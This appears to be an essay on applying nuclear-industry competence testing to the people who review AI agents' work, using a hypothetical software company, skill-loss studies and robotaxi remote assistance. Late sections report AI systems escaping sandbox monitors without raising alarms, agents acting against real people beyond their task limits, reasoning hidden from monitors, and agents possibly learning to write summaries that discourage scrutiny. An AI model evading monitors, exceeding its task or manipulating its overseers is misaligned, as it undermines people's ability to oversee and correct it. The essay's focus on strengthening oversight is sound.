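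When a test gives no grounds for credit, reviewers can keep working and will probably still catch some errors, but the company can't count those catches in its safety case. Unless another safeguard covers the gap, the company has to assume that both harmful changes reach customers each month. ONR expects an employer in this position to identify how much risk the unsupported claim leaves uncovered, then set out remedies in order of priority.

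Some employers argue that the gap doesn't matter because the overall risk would be acceptable even if people always failed. ONR accepts that the risk calculation may be correct but still expects reasonable improvements. It worries that such arguments lead organisations to tolerate human error and rely more on their automatic protection.

ONR also recommends keeping a schedule of every human action claimed in a safety case, which can include who performs each one, what refresher training they need and when the supporting evidence is due for review. The software company could keep a similar schedule for its three error classes, with an expiry date for each catch rate. A manager approving a release five months after the last test could see whether the 90 percent catch rate was still valid.

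## Removing, reinstating and replacing overseers, and retraining when the AI changes

An expiry date on a test result is enough only if the same people keep checking the same AI. In an ordinary year, the software company should expect a reviewer to fail a check, the coding agents to get a new model, or an experienced reviewer to resign, so it needs rules for each in advance.

### Taking a reviewer off credited duty

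A reviewer who fails a check can keep reading changes, but a qualified colleague should also read each one and make the decision. The safety case then relies only on the colleague.

Leaving the reviewer in place would let through about one extra harmful change a year. Each reviewer sees about 0.2 harmful changes a month. A reviewer who catches half of them misses 0.1 a month, compared with 0.02 for a colleague who catches 90 percent. This difference raises the number the whole team misses from 0.2 to 0.28 a month.

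The cut-offs below are judgements that a real company would adjust.

| What happened | What the reviewer must do before their decisions count again |
|---|---|
| Caught 14 to 16 of the latest 21 planted errors | Pass a second test |
| Caught 13 or fewer, or missed most of one class | Retrain on the missed classes, pass a larger test and return under supervision |
| Did fewer than 27 of the quarter's 36 simulated changes | Make up the missed exercises and pass a short test |
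| Was away for more than six weeks | Catch up on what has changed, then do the same |

ONR gives the example of an engineer on restricted duties who may work on most instruments but not on the safety circuits called guard lines. A restriction like that is harder to apply in code review, because a change that seems unrelated to access control can remove an access check. Unless the company can reliably identify the risky changes in advance, it should stop the reviewer from reviewing any changes.

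Someone also has to look at the changes the reviewer has already approved. Six months of work is 1,200 changes, and if one in ten touches an access check, rereading those 120 takes 40 hours. If the reviewer had been missing nearly all lost access checks, there is roughly a three in ten chance that at least one got through in those six months, so the reread is worth doing.

Reviewers who are removed should keep their full pay. ONR wants managers to encourage people to raise doubts about their own competence, and few will do so if it lowers their pay.

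### Retraining and return

Before retraining a reviewer, the company should repeat the comparison described at the start to check whether the reviewer has lost skill. ONR also expects the employer to ask which part of its training contributed to a shortfall.

The return test should be larger than the routine one. A reviewer who catches only 70 percent of errors has about a one in five chance of catching at least 17 of 21 errors, and nearly an even chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. If the test has 42 errors and allows seven misses, that reviewer passes only 4 percent of the time, while one who catches 90 percent passes 95 percent of the time. The company can use errors it prepared for colleagues, as long as this reviewer has never seen them.

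It should also limit how soon people can try again. Under the NRC's *Re-applications* rule, someone who fails the reactor operator's licence examination must wait two months before applying again, and the employer must describe the extra training in detail.

Last, the reviewer works under supervision. American operators work 40 hours under a colleague after a lapse, and in that time a reviewer would check 120 code changes. Almost all of those would be harmless, so the supervised period brings the reviewer up to date but can't replace the test. Someone who fails the larger test twice should move to other work.

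### When too few qualified reviewers are left

With ten reviewers, each spends 200 of the 240 minutes available per day on first readings. With nine, that rises to 222 minutes, which leaves 18 for rereading corrected changes. With eight, each would need 250 minutes, more than are available.

If eight reviewers keep to their normal load, they can read 1,600 changes a month. The company can hold back the other 400 or release them unread. If it releases them, it must assume that the harmful changes among them, 0.4 a month on average, all reach customers. Adding the 0.16 that the eight reviewers miss gives 0.56 a month, almost three times the figure in the safety case. The company should choose between these options before it is short of reviewers, because holding back a fifth of all changes will be unpopular.

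A better answer is to keep deputies. ONR expects people who stand in for others to stay competent in the main safety tasks, even if they could not do the whole job permanently. Two developers from another team could each review 20 live changes a month without the scanner, do the 12 simulated ones and take the yearly tests. This would take each of them about 13 hours a month. The company could also hire contractors, but under ONR's approach it would still be responsible for their competence and would have to hold them to the same standard as its own staff.

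### Treating a new model as a plant modification

When a nuclear plant changes its equipment, ONR expects the employer to state the "delta", the difference between the competence people have and what they now need. The employer must also say how it will close the gap and how it will confirm that it has. Any extra training has to come before the modified plant starts operating. The employer should drop training that the change has made obsolete and check that the safety case's claims about people still hold.

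A new version of an AI model should get the same treatment, even if the reviewer's screen hasn't changed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its coding agent succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of the AI, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Many of the company's staff also thought its AI's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 but had since become about equal. Reviewers who have learned to distrust clumsy code lose a useful clue when the code improves, and the remaining errors may be harder to see.

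A month's trial of a new AI version would not show how its errors differ from the old version's. At one harmful change per thousand assignments, a trial of 2,000 would produce about two, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The company should instead give both versions the same few hundred assignments, chosen because they are likely to produce errors in the three classes, and compare the results. The comparison might show that the old version usually deleted access checks, while the new one more often leaves them out of pages it rewrites.

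ONR considers briefings best for refreshing what people already know, and weaker than other methods for building competence. An email about the new version would not be enough, so reviewers need practice on the new kind of error before launch. Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor required the plant's simulator to be ready for training a year before the reactor started up. The software company can run the new model on a copy of its program for a few weeks and turn the errors into exercises.

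To confirm that the team catches at least 90 percent of the new kind, the company could plant 61 examples and allow two misses. Preparing the examples takes 122 hours and reading them takes another 20, so three new versions a year would take about 430 hours, more than the 300 that the whole yearly test takes. To save time, the company could reasonably skip every other version. It could also keep the new model away from customer data until the team has passed. If the supplier retires the old model on a fixed date and the team isn't ready, the company has to withdraw the claim on that date.

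### What should trigger a test between scheduled ones

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The agents get a new model, new tools or wider permissions | The whole team, on the kinds of error that may have changed |
| The scanner or the review software changes | The whole team, on the work the change affects |
| Three harmful changes reach customers in a quarter | The whole team, on the classes involved |
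| One reviewer's false alarms rise sharply or their reading time drops | That reviewer, on all classes |

The threshold of three comes from the safety case. If 0.2 harmful changes a month get through, the company should expect 0.6 a quarter, and three or more would occur by chance in about 2 percent of quarters. The company should still investigate every harmful change it finds, because customers won't notice them all.

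An investigation does not have to end in retraining. When NRC inspectors review how a plant responded to its operators' mistakes, they include at least one case in which the plant gave no extra training, and check whether that decision was sound. The software company should likewise write down why it decided against a test.

Small changes also add up. ONR warns of "organisational drift" when a company reorganises repeatedly, and a model that receives a minor update every few weeks could drift in the same way. After perhaps three updates that seemed too small to matter, the company should repeat the comparison with the version its reviewers were last tested on.

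### What beginners learn when AI writes the code

The company's reviewers learned to recognise a missing access check by writing and repairing code themselves. Their successors may never do that.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects this kind of learning. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had programmed in Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work quickly.

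The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without AI. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

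Recordings of participants' screens showed six ways of using the assistant. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives these figures:

| What participants did | People | Minutes on task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
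| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, and a quiz taken minutes after the task doesn't measure what people would remember months later.

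### Learners who kept what they gained

Other experiments have found that AI help can leave people better at working alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had been given access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

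*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. On average, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and they kept some of that improvement when the AI was down. But a support agent soon sees how a customer reacts to a reply, whereas a code reviewer may never hear about a missed error.

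The results are less encouraging when the AI supplies answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers a group of trials with 1,222 participants, in which people did better with AI and then worse without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Most of these comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's six groups, because people chose what to ask for. A school experiment that Tsipursky describes avoids this by randomly assigning the type of assistant. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, or without AI. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as that group. The company should therefore give trainees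 an assistant that withholds the solution, which is safer than trusting them to ask only for explanations.

It also should not judge trainees by the work they do with AI. During practice, the chatbot group had outscored the students without AI by 48 percent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, likewise found that people's results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it.

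### What engineers at an AI company report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", which is that supervising AI takes coding skills that using it may weaken. One was more concerned about being able to use AI safely than about working without it. Another sometimes solved problems without AI to stay sharp. A security engineer recalled a proposed solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

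Others were relaxed about it. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another thought testing ideas faster had helped them learn. These are opinions, and the respondents knew their employer could see who said what. The survey didn't test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors.

Since then, the amount of code to supervise has grown. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. One employee had not written any for about five months. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. It found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the finding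 doesn't show what share of errors its engineers normally catch.

Several people in the survey said that junior staff now ask the AI questions they used to ask colleagues, a change that affects succession more directly. One senior engineer was sad about this but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Even so, a senior who hears fewer questions has fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

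### Why companies leave the training to someone else

A single company can avoid training beginners by hiring experienced people, but someone has to train those people first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, said the company was hiring more highly experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater".

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model why employers may not keep workers in practice. Two identical firms each decide how much work to give a worker who is less productive than the AI. Giving the worker more lowers output now but builds skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. After the first period, workers choose between the firms again. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so each can expect half of the later profit from a worker's skill, whichever firm built it.

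If workers pay little attention to how much a job will teach them, firms in the model invest no more in skill than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less. In one numerical example with two firms, the one that doesn't train its workers at all earns about 4 percent more per worker than the one that trains them fully.

Worker mobility can also encourage firms to train, because workers who care about learning will join the firm that offers more training. But this may not help beginners. A firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers when they can't leave, but competition for workers who can leave may shift that practice to those whose skill is already closest to the AI's.

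The model also shows why a more reliable AI makes skill harder to maintain:

share of work needed to keep skill steady = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + erosion rate)

In one illustration, Singh and colleagues use an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5. At those rates, a worker has to be involved in 57 percent of the work if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and in 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. The result depends on the assumption that people learn partly from the AI's failures. The software company can replace some of those failures with simulated errors.

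A code reviewer can catch errors the AI makes when it appears to be working normally, so the company gets some return on training one before any outage, even if the trainee later leaves. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that involving a less productive worker always lowers output while the AI is running.

Singh and colleagues list measures that employers already use, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. A trainee reviewer could spend three months writing and repairing code by hand, with an assistant that only explains. For the next six months, they could review changes without the scanner while a qualified colleague makes the decisions, and then take the 42-error test. If one reviewer in ten leaves each year and training takes nine months, the company needs an average of 0.75 trainees, so it should have one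 most of the time.

### One year with a failure, a new model and a departure

| Month | What happens | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|
| January | A trainee starts | Ten reviewers |
| March | A reviewer fails | Nine reviewers and two deputies |
| July | The reviewer returns | Ten reviewers |
| August | The team fails its test for a new model | Ten reviewers, with the old model |
| September | The team passes and the new model goes live | Ten reviewers |
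| October | An experienced reviewer leaves and the trainee qualifies | Ten reviewers |

The latest results in March show that the reviewer caught 12 of 21 planted errors and missed six of the seven lost access checks. The comparison test suggests the reviewer has lost skill, so retraining begins. The two deputies each take on 100 changes a month, so their own team loses 33 hours of each deputy's time.

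The company then has to decide whether it can still claim that the team catches 90 percent of lost access checks. The other nine reviewers missed one of 63, which supports the claim. Leaving out the lowest scorer would normally be cheating, because a low score is partly bad luck and any team looks better without its lowest scorer. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation here, because someone who catches 90 percent of errors would miss six or more out of seven fewer than once in 100,000 tests. The company can keep the claim from March onwards, but it has to correct the figure for the months when the lowest scorer was deciding alone.

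In August, the team misses nine of the 61 errors typical of the new model. That result supports a catch rate of only about 76 percent. If such errors made up half of all harmful changes, launching immediately would let 0.34 harmful changes a month reach customers instead of 0.2. The company could accept that increase and rewrite its safety case, but it chooses to wait a month. It adds the new errors to the exercises and tests the team on 61 fresh examples, and the team misses two.

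The reviewer who resigns in October gives one month's notice, but the team is never short because the trainee started in January. If the company had waited for the resignation before looking for a successor, nine reviewers and the deputies would have had to cover the work until the following summer. Training a successor takes about 1,440 working hours, far more than all the year's tests, and the trainee could leave for a competitor the month after qualifying. A second trainee starts in November.

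## Whether AI oversight should be held to the nuclear standard

The hypothetical software company chooses to test and retrain its reviewers because its safety case depends on them, whereas an employer of reactor operators must test and retrain them. Driverless-vehicle companies also employ people to help when the AI is unsure, and in early 2026 several explained in writing how they train and check those people.

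### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

When a driverless vehicle can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a person in a control centre. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has about 70 of these remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. Each request is answered by an assistant certified for that type of question, and the exchange usually takes seconds.

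In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, sent one of the fuller replies. The table compares its reply with three others.

| Company | Before working alone | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance measures and investigation of errors |
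| May Mobility | A course lasting several days, scored simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles | Managers observe shifts and review logged sessions |
| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Regular training, with measures of success and speed |
| Tesla | Classroom and in-car training, then simulated cases with a passing score | Random audits of real cases |

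Some of this resembles nuclear practice. If Tesla finds a gap in an assistant's knowledge during an audit, it takes that person off duty for coaching. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations, which helps keep exercises realistic. But none of these four companies says how often it retests everyone, and none gives its assistants' scores. Audits of real cases also can't show how an assistant would handle a dangerous case that hasn't come up.

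In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene, and that no federal standards govern the work. Markey asked the national road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

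California went further in April 2026, when its vehicle regulator finalised rules that set licensing and training requirements for remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also strengthen the safety-case requirements for all manufacturers, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The regulator could use these requirements to ask what safety benefit each company claims from its assistants.

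### AI developers, hospitals and banks

AI does much of the monitoring at AI developers. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alert can then trigger human review. A person who sees only the alerts, much like the Swedish radiologists, gets little practice at finding what the AI missed.

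AISI acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems. It wants to work out best practice with the industry rather than impose checks on developers, and that best practice could later inform formal standards.

The mammogram minimums described earlier cover only how many images a doctor reads. The EU's AI Act will require overseers to be competent but sets no test of their competence.

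American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which 230 American bank professionals named the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. The most common answer was reviewers' deference to AI, at 34 percent, followed by misaligned incentives at 27 percent and a skills gap at 21 percent. The survey collected opinions and did not measure error rates.

### A quiet record proves little

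The best argument for nuclear-style checks is that nobody knows an untested overseer's catch rate, and it takes a long time to learn it from ordinary work. Suppose one in five of the harmful changes that reach the software company's customers is discovered within three months. A team that catches 90 percent of harmful changes then has an 89 percent chance of a quarter with no reported harm, compared with 55 percent for a team that catches only half. In most quarters, the weaker team's manager would have no reason to worry.

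The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that rules should require reviewers to have a "demonstrated ability" to override an AI, rather than merely be present, and that employers should provide structured practice without the AI. It judges oversight by whether the person could still do the job alone, and concludes that in many cases they could not.

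The article's evidence for that conclusion is thin. It notes that AI now correctly answers about 94 percent of a set of doctoral-level science questions, up from 39 percent in late 2023, while human experts manage about 65 percent. Those figures show AI overtaking its overseers, a problem that practice can't solve and that is different from overseers losing skill. The proposed test also doesn't quite match the work of reviewing, because a reviewer can notice a missing access check without being able to write the whole program, and a capable programmer can still miss an error in someone else's work.

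### Mitchell and colleagues' case, and the objections they answer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents damages the human abilities that oversight needs, and that developers should take those abilities as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They propose that developers build software that makes people think before approving, and that the organisations using it provide training, breaks and regular work without AI. They also want to separate the person who approves an agent's work from anyone who benefits when it is approved.

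Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that has no nuclear counterpart. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

They suggest testing overseers with planted errors and giving those who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may start working to score well rather than to oversee well. Their proposals are methods to combine, and fall well short of a licensing scheme.

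Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often over many steps, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their evidence of harm here is mainly users' own accounts and brain recordings from people writing essays, neither of which measures how many errors people catch. The colonoscopy studies did measure performance, but their results conflict. The objection therefore has some force. Skill loss in AI oversight may turn out to be small, and an employer can find out only by testing.

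A related view is that the loss of skill may be harmless. The researchers who wrote to the journal about the Polish study thought doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the job. They may be right wherever the old skill no longer protects anyone. The software company can't assume the loss is harmless while its safety case depends on reviewers finding errors with the scanner off.

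Another objection is that better explanations and records of an agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and do not reduce fatigue.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and AISI agrees that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave. If that changed, the safety case could rest on the AI's reliability and not depend on reviewers.

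### A reactor stays the same, but AI does not

American reactor operators rehearse 27 listed manoeuvres and faults, mostly on a simulator of their own plant. No such list exists for an AI agent that does open-ended work, and the agent's errors change as it improves. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote assistance sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles. The figure is now about 6 percent because the cars have become better at getting round them, so a remote assistant who trained on those obstacles in 2022 would now need that training in only a small share of sessions.

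This is a good reason not to copy the two-year cycle, but it doesn't rule out testing. The errors change faster than the harms. Showing one customer another customer's invoices is harmful whichever model writes the code. The company can keep its three classes of harm and replace the examples whenever its agents change.

Some errors will still be of a kind nobody imagined. A test can't measure how often reviewers catch these, so the safety case should not include a claim that reviewers catch them.

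### Few simulators and fewer examiners

The lack of a simulator is a small problem for work done on a screen, because a copy of the reviewer's ordinary software will do. Tests are harder to build for long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Checking such work should take less time than doing it, but before an employer plants an error in a long piece of work, someone has to establish that the rest of it is sound.

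Finding an examiner is harder, because a company that marks its own reviewers has the same reason to be lenient as a nuclear plant, but no NRC inspectors check its marking. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose work American Banker describes, recommends periodic reviews by outside specialists, who have not become complacent through familiarity. The software company could pay one to plant 29 errors a year and compare the result with its own tests. That sample is too small to measure the catch rate precisely, but it would show whether the company's own tests were far too easy.

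### What testing costs, and whether firms would drop the reviewers

Human checking is already expensive. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall expects businesses to be tempted to remove the person, because they buy agents to replace people. Compulsory tests for overseers would add to that temptation by making human checking more expensive.

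At the software company, reading 2,000 changes at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours a month. The practice plan takes 94 hours, and the tests, including those for three new models a year, take about 61. The table shows the staff time spent per harmful change stopped.

| Team | Hours a month | Harmful changes stopped | Hours for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, still catching 90 percent | 667 | 1.8 | 370 |
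| Practised and tested, catching 90 percent | 822 | 1.8 | 457 |
| Untested, slipped to 50 percent | 667 | 1.0 | 667 |

If skill never fades, the programme raises the cost of stopping each harmful change by nearly a quarter and provides only reassurance. If an untested team would slip below about 73 percent, the programme more than pays for itself. This assumes the programme works and excludes the cost of training successors. A manager can't tell which case applies to their team without testing it.

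Requiring tests only when a firm makes claims about its reviewers' performance also weakens the incentive to dismiss them. A firm that can't afford tests could keep its reviewers without claiming any safety benefit from them. It would lose only the right to tell customers or regulators that its reviewers stop 90 percent of harmful changes. Without such a rule, a firm that makes that claim without testing has lower costs than a competitor whose tests support it.

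A firm may still decide that reviewers it can't count aren't worth paying, and then its safety case has to rely on something else.

### Work that outgrows its reviewers

Some AI work may be too long or too opaque for anyone to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length is up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

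*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The task lengths are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically off.

Suppose checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it. A 27-hour task then takes 2.7 hours to check, so someone with four hours a day for reviewing could check one a day. If the trend continued for a year, the task would grow to about 270 hours and the check to 27. That check would take nearly seven days of reviewing, and practice could not bring it back to 20 minutes.

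Employers can require agents to submit work for human approval in smaller pieces, although a harmful change split this way may look harmless in each piece. The tasks behind METR's 27-hour figure have checkable answers, so software can often do part of the checking.

People still have more to offer than AI in work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this is also the hardest to test, because examiners may disagree about what counts as an error. An employer could still test narrower abilities, such as whether a reviewer notices that a research plan would switch off a safeguard.

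Overseers may also lose the evidence they rely on. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One result, described by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

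AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can do. An automated monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The conditions were artificial, because the researchers had told the model to escape and switched off its safeguards. The results also exclude the 64 percent of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

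These tests used an automated monitor, so the 45 percent figure doesn't directly measure human performance. But a person who relies on the agent's written reasoning would lack the same evidence, and training can't restore reasoning that the agent never wrote down. A code reviewer is better placed because a deleted access check is visible in the program, whatever the agent was thinking. Someone who has to judge an agent's intentions from its actions has much less evidence, and Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability.

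### Safeguards that don't need a skilled overseer

An employer that can't keep people skilled, or can't show that it has, can look for another safeguard.

A second automated checker is the most promising option for software. Suppose the company relied on two checkers that each catch 80 percent of harmful changes. If their misses were unrelated, 0.08 harmful changes a month would reach customers, fewer than the 0.2 the company claims with people. The figure would rise to 0.2 if the second checker missed half of what the first had missed, and to 0.3 if it missed three-quarters, perhaps because both ran on the same model.

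The company can measure that overlap by planting errors. This is easier than testing people, because a checker can read thousands of changes without tiring. For accidental errors, I see no reason to prefer people to a second checker with better test results.

 

Planted mistakes don't show whether a checker would catch an agent that was trying to hide something, though, and AISI's sandbox results are a reason for caution about this.

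Stopping the work is another option. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that most testing could resume around the start of October, after the institute had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design.

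A pause delays work but requires little skill once someone knows there is a problem. The software company can pause when its scanner goes down, because most releases can wait. Pausing doesn't help with an error that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't suit work where delay is dangerous, such as checking a brain scan for bleeding, an example from Gaube and colleagues.

The remaining option is to design the system so that safety doesn't depend on the person. Aurora argues that if no remote assistant answers a truck's request, the truck should still be safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. All seven companies also told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

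A Waymo incident casts doubt on that. Federal accident investigators found that the car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can introduce an error even when the company's argument doesn't rely on that person to catch any. A company making this argument should therefore test its vehicles with wrong advice as well as with none.

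### Matching the checks to the claim

The checks an overseer needs depend on what the safety argument claims from them, whatever their job title.

| Claim about the person | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk reduction | An assistant whose advice a vehicle can safely ignore | Basic training; tests of the system with late, missing and wrong advice |
| Fewer common errors, which soon come to light | Someone who corrects AI-drafted replies to customers | An initial assessment; regular audits of finished work |
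| A stated catch rate for rare, serious errors | The software company's reviewers | Practice; planted errors; retests when the AI changes; removal after failure; an expiry date |
| The last barrier against severe or irreversible harm | Someone who must stop an agent that controls part of a power grid | All of the above, plus individual qualification, outside examiners and reports to a regulator |
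| Detection of errors that people have not been shown to find | Someone who approves weeks of AI work in a few minutes | None would be enough; the employer needs another safeguard or must restrict the work |

Only the fourth row warrants something close to the full nuclear regime. Applying it to everyone who reads an AI's output would waste money and encourage box-ticking. In the third row, people should have to prove their ability before a safety case relies on it, as the nuclear standard requires, but their employer can run most of those checks, with an occasional outside test.

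One job can fall into several rows. Waymo's assistants spend nearly all their time giving advice, but specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo replied to Markey, it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's assistants can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. If a safety argument depends on either action, the people who perform it need to practise it and pass tests on it, however well they give advice.

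A role can also move to a different row without anyone retraining for it. If the software company retired its scanner to save money, its reviewers would become the last check before release. For a change that permanently destroys customer records, that could immediately move the reviewers into the fourth row.
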